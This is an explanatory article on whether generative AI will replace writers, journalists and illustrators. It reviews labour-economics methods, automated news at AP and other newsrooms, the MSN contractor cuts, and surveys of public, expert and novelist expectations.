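# Will AI replace writers, journalists and illustrators? Public expectations and the evidence so far

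## What it means for AI to replace a creative job

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text or images in response to a written request. They reached the general public in 2022, first as image generators and then, in November, as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In seconds, they can produce product descriptions, match reports and book cover illustrations, which people make for a living. Many people therefore expect jobs in writing, journalism and illustration to become scarcer or disappear. Testing that expectation requires evidence about jobs and pay, as well as care with the word "replace", which can refer to several different events.

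### The workers

Journalists research topics, cultivate sources, interview people and write up what they find. Copywriters write slogans, advertisements and other promotional text. Their work overlaps with that of content writers, who write blog posts and web pages on whatever subject a client needs. Illustrators draw pictures for books, magazines and products such as greeting cards, calendars and wrapping paper.

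Many of these people work for themselves, though the share varies widely by trade. The United States had about 49,300 journalists in 2024, of whom 16% were self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*. The bureau counts copywriters as writers and authors, a category that also includes novelists and screenwriters. Its *Writers and Authors* profile puts that category at about 140,300 jobs in 2025, 65% of them held by the self-employed. *Craft and Fine Artists* groups illustrators with painters and sculptors in a category of 28,900 jobs, which is part of a wider group that is 58% self-employed.

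Freelancers have no job to lose in the usual sense. Clients order and pay for one article or picture at a time, so a client who switches to a generative model just stops ordering. The freelancer gets no notice, no layoff appears in the statistics, and she may still call herself an illustrator while earning half her former income. The effect can also appear sooner than it would among staff. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) points out that jobs on online labour markets are mostly short and on demand, which leaves them especially vulnerable to swings in demand.

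### Four outcomes under one word

Someone who predicts that AI will replace writers or artists may mean any of four outcomes. The mildest is that AI automates a task, as when a reporter uses software to transcribe an interview and spends the saved hour making phone calls. The second is that pay per piece falls, as when a client who used to pay $200 for a blog post offers $80 because a chatbot can write the first draft. The third is that employers hire fewer people, often without dismissing anyone, as when an advertising agency doesn't replace a junior copywriter who resigns. The fourth is that the occupation disappears. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a newspaper can automate half of its reporters' tasks without cutting any of their jobs, and a copywriter can earn half as much even if she keeps all her clients.

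Occupations rarely disappear. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) follows the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, and telegraph operators because newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. Machines took over many tasks in those sixty years, but almost never all the tasks in an occupation.

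Partial automation can still put people out of work. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out finished pages themselves, and employment moved from typesetters to designers.

Bessen's data end before generative models appeared, and he acknowledged that future AI might automate whole jobs. A chatbot that writes a finished article from a one-line instruction resembles the automatic lift more than desktop publishing software did. The census history is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that these jobs will disappear, but it has little bearing on pay or hiring.

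### Substitutes and complements

Economists usually ask the narrower question of whether a tool raises or lowers demand for the people who do the work. A tool is a substitute for workers if making it cheaper or better lowers demand for their labour, and a complement if doing so raises that demand. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives self-checkout machines as an example of a substitute for cashiers and autopilots as an example of a complement to pilots.

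The same software can replace people in some tasks and increase demand for their work in others. In the model that most of this research uses, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less, so people and machines compete for each task. But a finished product needs all of its tasks. If software makes an illustration's colouring and backgrounds cheaper, demand may rise for the remaining work of agreeing an idea with the client and drawing the figures, provided that clients want more pictures at the lower price.

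Suppose illustrators in a town draw 100 pictures a month. Each picture takes ten hours, and they charge $50 an hour, or $500 a picture. AI then halves the time to five hours, and competition lowers the price to $250.

| Invented case | Pictures ordered from illustrators | Hours per picture | Paid hours | Clients' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Orders rise by half | 150 | 5 | 750 | $37,500 |
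| Orders triple | 300 | 5 | 1,500 | $75,000 |

When AI halves the hours per picture, orders must double, to 200 pictures, to keep paid hours the same. If orders rise by only half, a quarter of the paid work is gone and AI has acted as a substitute. If they triple, paid work grows by half and AI has acted as a complement. Because the hourly rate has not changed, paid hours rise or fall with clients' total spending on illustration. Bessen describes a similar case in nineteenth-century weaving, where machines cut the labour needed for a yard of cloth by 98% but the number of weaving jobs still rose, because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth.

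Illustration may not follow the same path as cloth, and the example depends on three unstated assumptions. One is that the price of an order falls by no greater a proportion than the hours it takes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues distinguish tools that take over the less expert part of a job, which can raise specialists' wages, from tools that let more people do expert work, which increase the number of applicants and can lower wages. If newcomers with image generators drive the price down to $150 an order, 300 orders still take 1,500 hours of work but bring in $45,000, less than the illustrators earned before AI.

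It also matters who uses the tool. Many freelancers use the same software that their clients could use instead of hiring them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) examines this situation among freelancers in Bangladesh. Suppose the number of pictures triples to 300, but clients generate 180 of them themselves. Illustrators then draw the other 120, for 600 hours of paid work.

The last assumption is about how the lost work is spread among people. A fall from 1,000 paid hours to 750 could mean that ten illustrators each lose a quarter of their work, or that two or three of them leave the trade and the rest work as much as before. A headcount would show a decline only in the second case.

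Crowding out is a fall in human-made output or sales because AI-made work enters the same market. The AI-made work competes for buyers and attention, so an illustrator can lose sales even if neither she nor her clients use a generative model. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* reports that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, posted less after the launch of a prominent image generator, and their pictures drew fewer bookmarks.

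### Exposure

To look for such effects, researchers first estimate each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. They commonly start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and have experts, workers or a language model rate every task. One common test is whether a model could do the task at least as well in half the time. If six of a copywriter's ten equally important tasks passed, the occupation would score 60%.

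That score leaves out prices, wages and demand, so it would be 60% whether clients' orders doubled or collapsed, and it does not mean that six in ten copywriters will lose their jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that exposure scores do not measure how likely firms are to adopt the technology, that they are based on the present way of working, which a new technology may change altogether, and that they are ultimately opinions, which go out of date as models improve. Researchers also disagree about whether a high score is bad for the worker. Christos Makridis, describing his study of artists for the Association for Cultural Economics International in 2026, calls his exposure index a ranking and "not an automation rate".

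Employers also change the tasks within jobs, so the work in an occupation can change even if its name and number of workers stay the same. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI, based on the tasks each described. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs and about 39% from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs.

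### Telling AI's effect from everything else

Demand for writing could fall after November 2022 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Researchers usually account for this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period. The invented figures below show monthly job posts on a freelance platform, a website such as Upwork where clients post jobs and independent workers bid for them.

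| Invented job posts per month | Before November 2022 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jobs | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Manual jobs | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Suppose writing posts fall from 1,000 to 700 after ChatGPT's release, while posts for manual work, which a chatbot cannot do, fall by a tenth. If writing had also fallen by a tenth, 900 posts would remain. The other 200 lost posts, a gap of 20 percentage points, are the estimated effect of whatever hit writing but not manual work. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 300 lost posts to ChatGPT. Real estimates also take this relative form. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* cites a platform study in which posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

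This comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved alike without generative AI. Researchers can't observe whether that is true. They can only check whether the groups moved together beforehand, and in the wider labour market there is some doubt that they did. Job vacancies in the most exposed US occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply, more than six months before ChatGPT, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*. Interest rates were rising at about that time, and Sweden's central bank began raising them in April 2022, according to an article in ProMarket. If higher interest rates hurt office jobs more than manual ones, the method will wrongly attribute that damage to AI.

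Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose payroll study had found a decline in entry-level employment in exposed occupations, reply that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in those occupations. *You're (not) Hired*, a study on the US Census Bureau's website, partly supports both sides. Hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, but some of the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. An estimate of AI's effect is more trustworthy when it rests on a sudden change at ChatGPT's release than when it extends a gap that was already widening.

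AI can also affect the comparison group. If clients save money on copy and spend it on manual jobs, AI increases the number of manual job posts, and the gap between the two groups overstates the loss in writing jobs.

### Four kinds of evidence

Much of the early research on writers and artists uses platform data because they have exact dates and register changes quickly. These data leave out staff jobs and freelancers whose clients contact them directly. They also don't show why a client stopped posting. The client may have turned to ChatGPT, hired someone elsewhere or dropped the project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that changes in clients' needs and in specialised software also shift demand between kinds of work.

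Official statistics cover whole countries over many years, but those collected from employers leave out self-employed creative workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for newspaper publishers, for instance, include only wage and salary staff. The bureau's pay data for writers also exclude the self-employed, who make up nearly two thirds of the occupation. Government household surveys include the self-employed, but their categories can be too broad to show changes in a particular job. A category that combines illustrators with painters and sculptors can hold steady while commercial illustration declines.

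Researchers can survey workers directly about whether they use AI and how their income has changed, but the results depend on who answers and who uses the tools. Makridis found that workers who often used AI reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of that pattern faded once he accounted for lasting differences between individuals. The pattern had largely reflected the kinds of people who use AI heavily, or the kinds of jobs they do. A survey of working illustrators also misses everyone who has already given up illustration.

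Experiments deal with that problem by randomly choosing who gets to use AI. The best-known writing experiment found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on a task by 40%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that most such studies set short, simple tasks in artificial conditions. Most also have no paying clients, so an experiment can measure the hours per picture in the illustrators' example, but not how many pictures clients will order.

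## News written by templates, 2006 to 2021

### Two opposite forecasts

In the early 2010s, writing and illustration looked safer from computers than much office work. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They gave writers and authors 3.8%, fine artists and illustrators 4.2%, editors 5.5%, graphic designers 8.2% and reporters 11%, compared with 48% for computer programmers.

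Frey and Osborne called "creative intelligence" an engineering bottleneck, meaning that engineers did not yet know how to automate it. A creative idea has to be both new and valuable. Computers could already produce new work. A program called AARON, for example, had made thousands of line drawings, which galleries around the world had shown. But for a computer to produce valuable work, programmers would have to state what people value clearly enough to write it into code, which is harder because values differ between cultures and change over time. Frey and Osborne therefore thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades.

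Their percentages are less precise than they look. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they thought computers could do every task in it. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgements from nine O\*NET ratings, such as how much originality, negotiation or finger dexterity a job requires, and applied it to all 702 occupations. Writers, illustrators and reporters were not among the 70, so the figures for those jobs come from the model alone. The model matched the hand judgements well on occupations held back from training, which shows that the judgements were consistent but not that they were right. Like Bessen's census history, the percentages concern whole occupations and reveal little about pay or hiring.

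Kristian Hammond, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, expected computers to write most news. He was also a founder of Narrative Science, a company that sold story-writing software. Popular Science's *Robot Journalist Will Snag Pulitzer By 2016, Predicts Robot-Journalist Programmer* (September 2011) reported that one of the company's founders expected a computer program to win a Pulitzer Prize within five years. Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism* attributes that forecast to Hammond, along with the one in its title. In January 2016, he was still predicting more than 90%, but within ten years, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016).

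No program had won a Pulitzer by 2016. The 90% forecast is about stories rather than jobs, which makes it less alarming for reporters. Software can reach 90% by writing stories that no editor would have paid a person to write. Hammond had described roughly that plan in an interview with Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*. He said the aim was to supply stories that publishers no longer had the staff to write. A struggling local newspaper could fill two more pages, sell advertisements on them and use the money to hire someone for the stories that software couldn't handle.

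### How software turns a table into a story

Narrative Science sold a template system, software that writes a story by inserting figures from a database into prepared sentences. The method is much older than the company. Around 1970, weather forecasters had software that chose from about eighty stock phrases according to the predicted wind, rain and temperature. Financial news services adopted the method because their clients pay for speed. In 2006, the information company Thomson announced that it would use software to generate some of its financial stories.

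A company's quarterly results show the method at its simplest. Suppose the software receives this table for an invented company:

| Field | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Company | Harlow Tools |
| Net income, third quarter | $4.2 million |
| Profit per share | 21 cents |
| Analysts' average forecast of profit per share | 18 cents |
| Revenue | $60.1 million |
| Analysts' average forecast of revenue | $61.0 million |

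The software first compares profit per share with the forecast. Since 21 is more than 18, it selects the sentence that contains "beat" and discards the one that contains "missed". It then compares revenue with its forecast and finds a shortfall. One result is good and the other bad, so it joins them with "but" where two good results would get "also". Finally it puts the sentences in an order that editors chose in advance:

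> Harlow Tools on Tuesday reported third-quarter net income of $4.2 million, or 21 cents a share. The results beat Wall Street expectations of 18 cents a share, but revenue of $60.1 million fell short of the $61 million that analysts had forecast.

A ball game takes more work, because the software also has to identify what was interesting about it. StatsMonkey, the Northwestern University project that grew into Narrative Science, wrote baseball stories from two records available online for many games. According to NBC Sports Philadelphia, these were the box score, a table of what each player and team did, and the play-by-play, a list of events in order. Hammond told Paskin that the company's software then checked whether each play changed the score, changed who was winning, or set up a play that did. Next it picked an "angle" for the whole game, such as a rout, a surprise victory or a back-and-forth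 contest. It also added what Hammond called "compulsories", such as a mention of the pitcher, which every baseball story needs.

Suppose the visitors lead 3–2 until the eighth inning, when a home player hits a double that brings in two runs, and the game ends 4–3. The software puts the double at the top of the story because it changed who was winning. It presents the game as a comeback because the lead changed late, and includes a sentence on the winning pitcher further down.

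People with sports writing experience, including one who covered high school games for the *Chicago Tribune*, had to supply all these rules. They decided how large a margin counts as a blowout, which differs between high school, college and professional football. They also adjusted the tone, because it is acceptable to write that a college player disappointed everybody, but not that a child in Little League did. The Big Ten Network, a college sports broadcaster, asked for a kind word about its teams even when they lost.

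Hammond described the task as making explicit to a machine everything that is implicit in a writer's skill. Frey and Osborne had identified much the same task as the main obstacle to automating creative work. Hammond's team could do it for baseball because a game has a score, a winner and a fairly settled list of events that matter. Nobody had a comparable list for a magazine feature or a book cover. Generative models later avoided the obstacle by learning from enormous numbers of existing texts and pictures, so nobody had to write the rules down.

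Template systems also depend on clean, structured data, meaning figures that fit in a spreadsheet. In July 2015 an automated Associated Press story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, although they had actually more than doubled in value. Netflix had split each share into seven, and the software had no rule for splits. For example, if a share doubles from $350 to $700 and the company then splits it into seven, each new share costs $100. Software that compares $100 with $350 will report a 71% fall.

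Even with perfect data, template software can only draw conclusions that someone has prepared for it. NPR once had its reporter Scott Horsley race a template system to write up financial results from the restaurant chain Denny's. The software finished first, with a plain statement that the company had made 10 cents a share, and could have written thousands of other stories in the time Horsley took. His version made a pun on the Grand Slam, a Denny's breakfast, and suggested that sales growth meant people were more willing to spend, which the software could not have done.

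### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

The best-documented test of how such software affects reporters' jobs comes from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency owned by its member news organisations. Its business reporters used to write about 300 stories a quarter on company results and did the calculations by hand. One compared the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk.

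Lou Ferrara, the AP managing editor in charge of business news, began testing automation in December 2012. In July 2014 AP started publishing stories generated by Wordsmith, a template system made by Automated Insights, using figures from Zacks Investment Research. A team of five reporters worked on the project. During testing, journalists compared the automated stories with company press releases and reported bugs before publication. In October the stories began going straight to AP's customers without that check.

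By January 2015 Wordsmith was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, and later that year Ferrara said it was 3,700. He also told Columbia Journalism Review that the share of earnings stories with errors had dropped from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software did not mistype or transpose digits. Even if AP's reporters had kept writing all 300 of their own stories, software would have written ten out of every eleven, so Hammond's prediction of 90% came true for AP's earnings stories in well under a year.

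Yet AP reported that nobody lost a job. Poynter (2015) repeated this from an Automated Insights press release, in which Ferrara said that automation "was never about replacing jobs". The claim comes from AP's management and a supplier in which AP owned a stake. It covers only the first six months, long before AP's buyouts of 2026. It is still plausible, because AP had not been paying anyone to write most of the new stories.

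Automation saved AP some labour, though less than people often assume. The editor overseeing the project estimated that it had freed about 20% of the time staff spent on earnings reports (White, *Automated earnings stories multiply*, on AP's own site). The Journalism.co.uk article gives the figure as 20% of staff time in general, which would be a far bigger saving. If earnings reports took up a tenth of a business desk's hours, the first version would free 2% of those hours and the second 20%. The editor's wording is more specific and probably more reliable.

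AP used the saved hours for breaking news and for investigative and explanatory stories, and it hired an "automation editor" to look for other processes to automate. Wordsmith was a substitute for reporters in the narrow task of writing earnings stories. The number of these stories rose tenfold, but the software wrote the extra ones, so demand for human writing of that kind did not grow. The reporters kept their jobs because AP had other work for them and chose to pay for it. A publisher under more financial pressure could have cut staff instead.

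To find out whether people read the extra stories, three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, studied stock trading. AP had added companies in stages, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, comparing trading in companies that AP had begun to cover with automated stories with trading in companies that it had not. AP expanded its coverage because software had made it cheap, not because the companies had become more newsworthy. The stories contained only public information and came out hours after the company's own announcement, so any extra trading was probably a response to the stories themselves.

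Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a sample of 2,433 mostly small companies whose earnings AP had never covered. Within a year of launching automated earnings stories in October 2014, AP was publishing one every quarter for two thirds of them. Trading in a company's shares in the two days after an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average once the stories began. It also became easier to buy or sell a large number of shares without moving the price. According to *I, Robot Journalist*, from the Foster School of Business, the extra traders were probably small investors, since professionals have the figures within seconds.

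The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism, reported a rise of about 38% from an earlier version of the study. The same version found that 57% of the companies AP was covering by late 2015 had received no AP coverage before automation. Automating those stories could not have taken work from AP reporters, who had not been covering the companies. AP's stories may still have drawn readers away from other financial news services that employed people to write about small companies, but the study measured trading, so it can't show whether this happened.

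### Ball games, earthquakes and elections

AP repeated the approach in 2016 with minor league baseball, the professional leagues below the top level. Jim Kennedy, its head of strategy, told Nieman Lab that AP had never assigned people to write about these games, so every automated story was an addition. The earlier plan to automate stories on lower-division college sport had run into trouble because coaches often entered the statistics themselves and nobody checked them strictly. Kennedy mentioned a goal of automating 80% of AP's content by 2020, which he called "more aspirational than real". An AP spokeswoman later conceded it was probably unrealistic.

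Other early projects produced stories that people had not been writing. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, used Narrative Science's software to write descriptions of more than 52,000 American schools. The *Los Angeles Times* used to report only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 homicides in Los Angeles County each year, usually the most sensational. From 2010 it used software to generate a short notice of every homicide from the coroner's records. Crime reporters used the notices to choose cases to investigate, and added details about the victims' lives. The programmer who wrote the code said it reduced reporters' and producers' workload, and the newspaper's journalists thought it enhanced the crime reporters' role instead of replacing them, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

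Quakebot, a program at the *Los Angeles Times*, takes the time, place and magnitude of an earthquake from US Geological Survey alerts, drafts a short story and leaves it for an editor to publish. Ken Schwencke, a reporter and programmer, began writing the program after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Poynter (2014) reported. On 17 March 2014 an earthquake woke Schwencke at 6:27 am. He found the draft waiting, and the story was online at 6:30, three minutes before the *Los Angeles Daily News* published its own, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday’s quake* (2014).

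The human check failed a year later. In May 2015, sensors in California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the Geological Survey mistook the signals for three earthquakes in California. Quakebot drafted a story on each, and the newspaper published all three.

The *Washington Post* used its own system, Heliograf, to report election results. Jeremy Gilbert, the newspaper's director of strategic initiatives, said Heliograf could publish an update every 30 to 90 seconds as officials counted the votes, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The newspaper would once have run a single story the next morning. No newsroom could have written that many updates by hand. Political reporters still had to explain why a candidate had won, because the vote counts didn't show that.

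By the end of the 2010s, some researchers were optimistic about jobs. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who ran a computational journalism lab at Northwestern, told Digiday's *Robot attack* that AI appeared to be creating jobs in journalism. People had to write the templates, set the thresholds and watch for errors. The best-known examples partly support him, but they come from newsrooms that chose to expand their coverage, and they rely mostly on those newsrooms' own accounts.

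Hammond's company, Narrative Science, turned from news to corporate reports, which were better business because companies have plenty of clean data and few people who want to write it up. The software company Salesforce bought Narrative Science in December 2021 and stopped selling its products separately.

### The cuts at MSN

In May 2020, Microsoft decided to replace about 27 contract journalists at its news site MSN with software. One of them, who had been reading about automation taking people's jobs, told *The Guardian* that "AI has taken my job". The software selected stories that other news organisations had already published, which had been the journalists' main task. Unlike Wordsmith, it did not write anything.

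That difference helps to explain why these journalists lost their jobs and AP's did not. AP's software took over one disliked part of a reporter's work, and most of its stories were ones reporters had not been writing. At MSN, the software took over selecting stories, which was most of the job. A homepage has room for only so many stories, so cheaper selection did not create demand for more. Unlike AP's business staff, the contractors had no reporting of their own to go back to, and Microsoft could end the arrangement without finding them other work.

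However, the same journalist warned that replacing the journalists was risky, because they had followed strict editorial guidelines to keep violent or inappropriate material away from readers.

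## What the public, experts and creative workers have expected since 2022

### Why expectations changed

After generative models became available to the public, creative work looked less safe from automation than Frey and Osborne had thought. Anyone could now ask a model for a poem or a poster and judge the result.

Public concern about AI in the US rose over several months after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2023), a US polling organisation, surveyed 11,004 adults on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after the release. It found that 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, almost the same as the 37% of a year earlier. The share reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

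That question is about daily life in general, but many people already expected AI to affect work. In the December 2022 survey, 62% thought AI would have a major impact on jobholders over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected it to affect them personally (UPI, 2023).

### How researchers build an exposure score

Researchers revised their estimates too. An influential set of scores came from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, along with about 2,000 broader work activities, and sorted them into three groups:

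- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about.
- **Exposure with extra software:** the chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could. Image generators count here.
- **No exposure:** neither would save that much time without lowering quality.

Each occupation then gets three scores. The low score counts only directly exposed tasks, and the high score also counts tasks that need extra software. The paper mostly uses the middle score, which gives those extra tasks half weight.

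Suppose an illustrator has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for two of them, such as writing to clients, and an image generator could halve it for another five. Her low score is 20%, which counts only the chatbot tasks, and her high score is 70%, which counts all seven. Her middle score is 45%, because image generation counts as extra software and those five tasks get half weight. The middle score therefore gives image generation less weight in her job than it gives text generation in a copywriter's.

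The authors did much of the sorting themselves, with help from people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. The human raters knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which the authors acknowledge may have biased their judgements.

| Occupation | Rated by | Score used | Exposed tasks | Average occupation |
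|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | People | Low | 69% | 14% |
| Writers and authors | People | Middle | 83% | 30% |
| Writers and authors | People | High | 100% | 46% |
| Web and digital interface designers | People | High | 100% | 46% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | GPT-4 | High | 100% | 55% |

These figures come from lists of the highest-scoring occupations, which do not include illustrators. Graphic designers appear only in a list of the occupations whose scores varied most. The journalists' 100% does little to set them apart, because GPT-4 gave that score to 86 occupations, including accountants. Writers stand out more clearly, because human raters gave them a middle score of 83%, nearly three times the average.

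In general, occupations that depend on writing skill scored higher, and those that depend on critical thinking scored lower. After accounting for other measures, the authors found that the jobs Frey and Osborne considered easiest to automate tended to score slightly lower than others. They attribute this to physical work, which a language model cannot do.

### Why a high score does not forecast job loss

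A score of 83% means that software could save writers a lot of time on most of their tasks. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. They suggested that jobs might first become more precarious ("e.g., writers becoming freelancers") and then be fully automated, but their scores do not measure whether this will happen.

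The scores also describe the models of early 2023. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call such scores "signals, not forecasts" and criticise policy studies that still rely on the 2023 figures. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the original instructions and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure, as wide as the gap between 20% and 72%. Their scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and least for purely physical or purely linguistic work. Writers' scores may therefore be more dependable than most, though reporters' scores are probably less so because reporters also have to win the trust of sources.

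Adding up tasks also ignores their order. In a model by Demirer and colleagues, which Lund and colleagues review, AI takes over runs of consecutive steps. A copywriter might research, draft and edit a product page in one sitting, and AI could do all three steps. A reporter might have just as many exposed tasks, but with phone calls and meetings in between, so a person would have to keep stepping in. The two workers could therefore face different risks even if they had the same score.

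AI exposure scores still have some predictive value. Lund and colleagues cite research by Dominski and Lee, who found that employment fell in highly exposed US occupations between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Another team found that no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained about 30% of the differences in risk between occupations.

### What the public expects

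On 12–18 August 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,410 US adults whether they thought artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. They could also answer "not sure". Of those surveyed, 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question word for word on 22–28 June 2026, and 71% of 3,488 adults expected fewer jobs. The share rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30 and from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over.

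The repeated wording matters because differences between polls can look like changes of opinion. In May 2023, Gallup found that 75% of 5,458 US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. Pew's lower figure of 64% in 2024 does not necessarily mean that people had become less pessimistic, because Gallup's published answers add up to 100% without any unsure respondents, while 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Excluding them raises Pew's figure to 76%, close to Gallup's, and the same adjustment raises the 2026 figure from 71% to 83%.

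Americans are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. TechSpot reported that 30% in the same poll feared their own job might become obsolete.

The best-known figure on creative work is about journalists. In the 2024 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) also asked about ten occupations, split into two sets of five, with a random half of the participants answering each set. Of the 2,709 adults asked about journalists, 59% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 17% expected not much difference, and 19% were unsure. For musicians, the only other creative occupation on the list, 45% expected fewer jobs. Pew did not ask about writers, illustrators or designers, and its June 2026 results on jobs contain no figures for particular occupations.

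Fewer Americans expected job losses in journalism (59%) than expected them overall (64%), so the journalism figure does not show that they considered the field especially vulnerable. Larger shares expected fewer jobs for cashiers (73%) and factory workers (67%), but only 33% expected fewer for truck drivers.

In March 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 US adults about 20 occupations. RCR Wireless' *AI will hit job market, brand satisfaction, operating costs* reports that 38% expected fewer opportunities for graphic designers, 30% for journalists and 21% for artists. The figure may be lower for artists than for designers because "artist" can suggest a painter with a gallery rather than someone who draws greeting cards. YouGov and Pew asked different questions, so their results don't show that pessimism about journalists doubled between the two polls.

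In the same month, YouGov asked 2,007 UK adults where AI would outperform people within five years. Writing website copy came near the top at 28%, just behind technical support at 29%. Art or graphic design got 20% and journalism only 8%. In the United States, YouGov found 22% for website copy and 18% for art or graphic design.

People can expect job losses without thinking that AI does the work well. In a 2024 survey, 59% of Americans expected fewer journalists, but only 39% said AI would write a news story at least as well as people whose job it is (19% said better and 20% about the same), according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists*. So at least a fifth expected journalism jobs to decline without saying that AI could already match a journalist. They may expect the models to improve, or publishers to accept worse stories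 because they are cheaper.

"Fewer jobs" is also a much weaker prediction than "replaced". The US had 49,300 journalists in 2024, and someone who expects 45,000 in 2044 would answer "fewer", as would someone who expects 500. The 59% is the share of people who chose that answer, whether they were certain or guessing, not the probability of a decline.

It is too early to tell whether these answers are right. The 20-year periods in Pew's questions end in 2044 and 2046, and Gallup's ten-year period ends in 2033. A fall in journalism jobs before then would fit the prediction, but it could reverse or have causes other than AI. YouGov's five-year period ends first, in March 2028, but judging those answers will require agreement on what it means to outperform a copywriter.

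### What AI experts expect

Pew asked 1,013 AI experts the same questions between 14 August and 31 October 2024. They were far less pessimistic than the public about jobs in general, but not about journalism.

| Share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
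| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

Although similar shares of the public and experts predicted a decline for journalists, only the experts singled journalism out. They were 21 percentage points more likely to predict a decline for journalists than for jobs overall, whereas the public was slightly less likely to do so. Experts were also more confident, with only 6% unsure.

Experts were otherwise fairly positive about AI's effect on creative work. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025), half of them expected AI to make little difference to the number of musicians, and 48% expected it to benefit arts and entertainment, compared with 20% of the public.

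Expertise in AI helps someone judge what software may be able to write in ten years, but it helps less in judging whether readers will pay for the result or how much advertising a newspaper will sell. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that many of the experts work in the industry they were assessing. That stake could make them too optimistic about jobs in general, but it does not explain why they were so pessimistic about journalists.

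Only 484 experts answered the question about journalists, and they did so in 2024, before two years of rapid progress in the models.

### What creative workers expect

Novelists are more pessimistic about their own work than most people are about theirs. Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran an anonymous survey of 258 published UK novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing between February and May 2025. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers. Collett also held interviews and focus groups around the country.

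*Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published by the University of Cambridge in November 2025, reports that 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to end up entirely replacing their work as fiction writers. This is a much stronger prediction than "fewer jobs", although the university gives no date for it. 85% expected AI to reduce their future income, so at least a third expected to earn less without thinking it likely that AI would replace them entirely.

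Novelists could lose their livelihoods to AI even if nobody ever bought a novel written by it. The median UK author earned £7,000 in 2022, and many authors support themselves with copywriting or translation. Collett says this other work is drying up because of generative AI, and 39% of the novelists said AI had already reduced their income.

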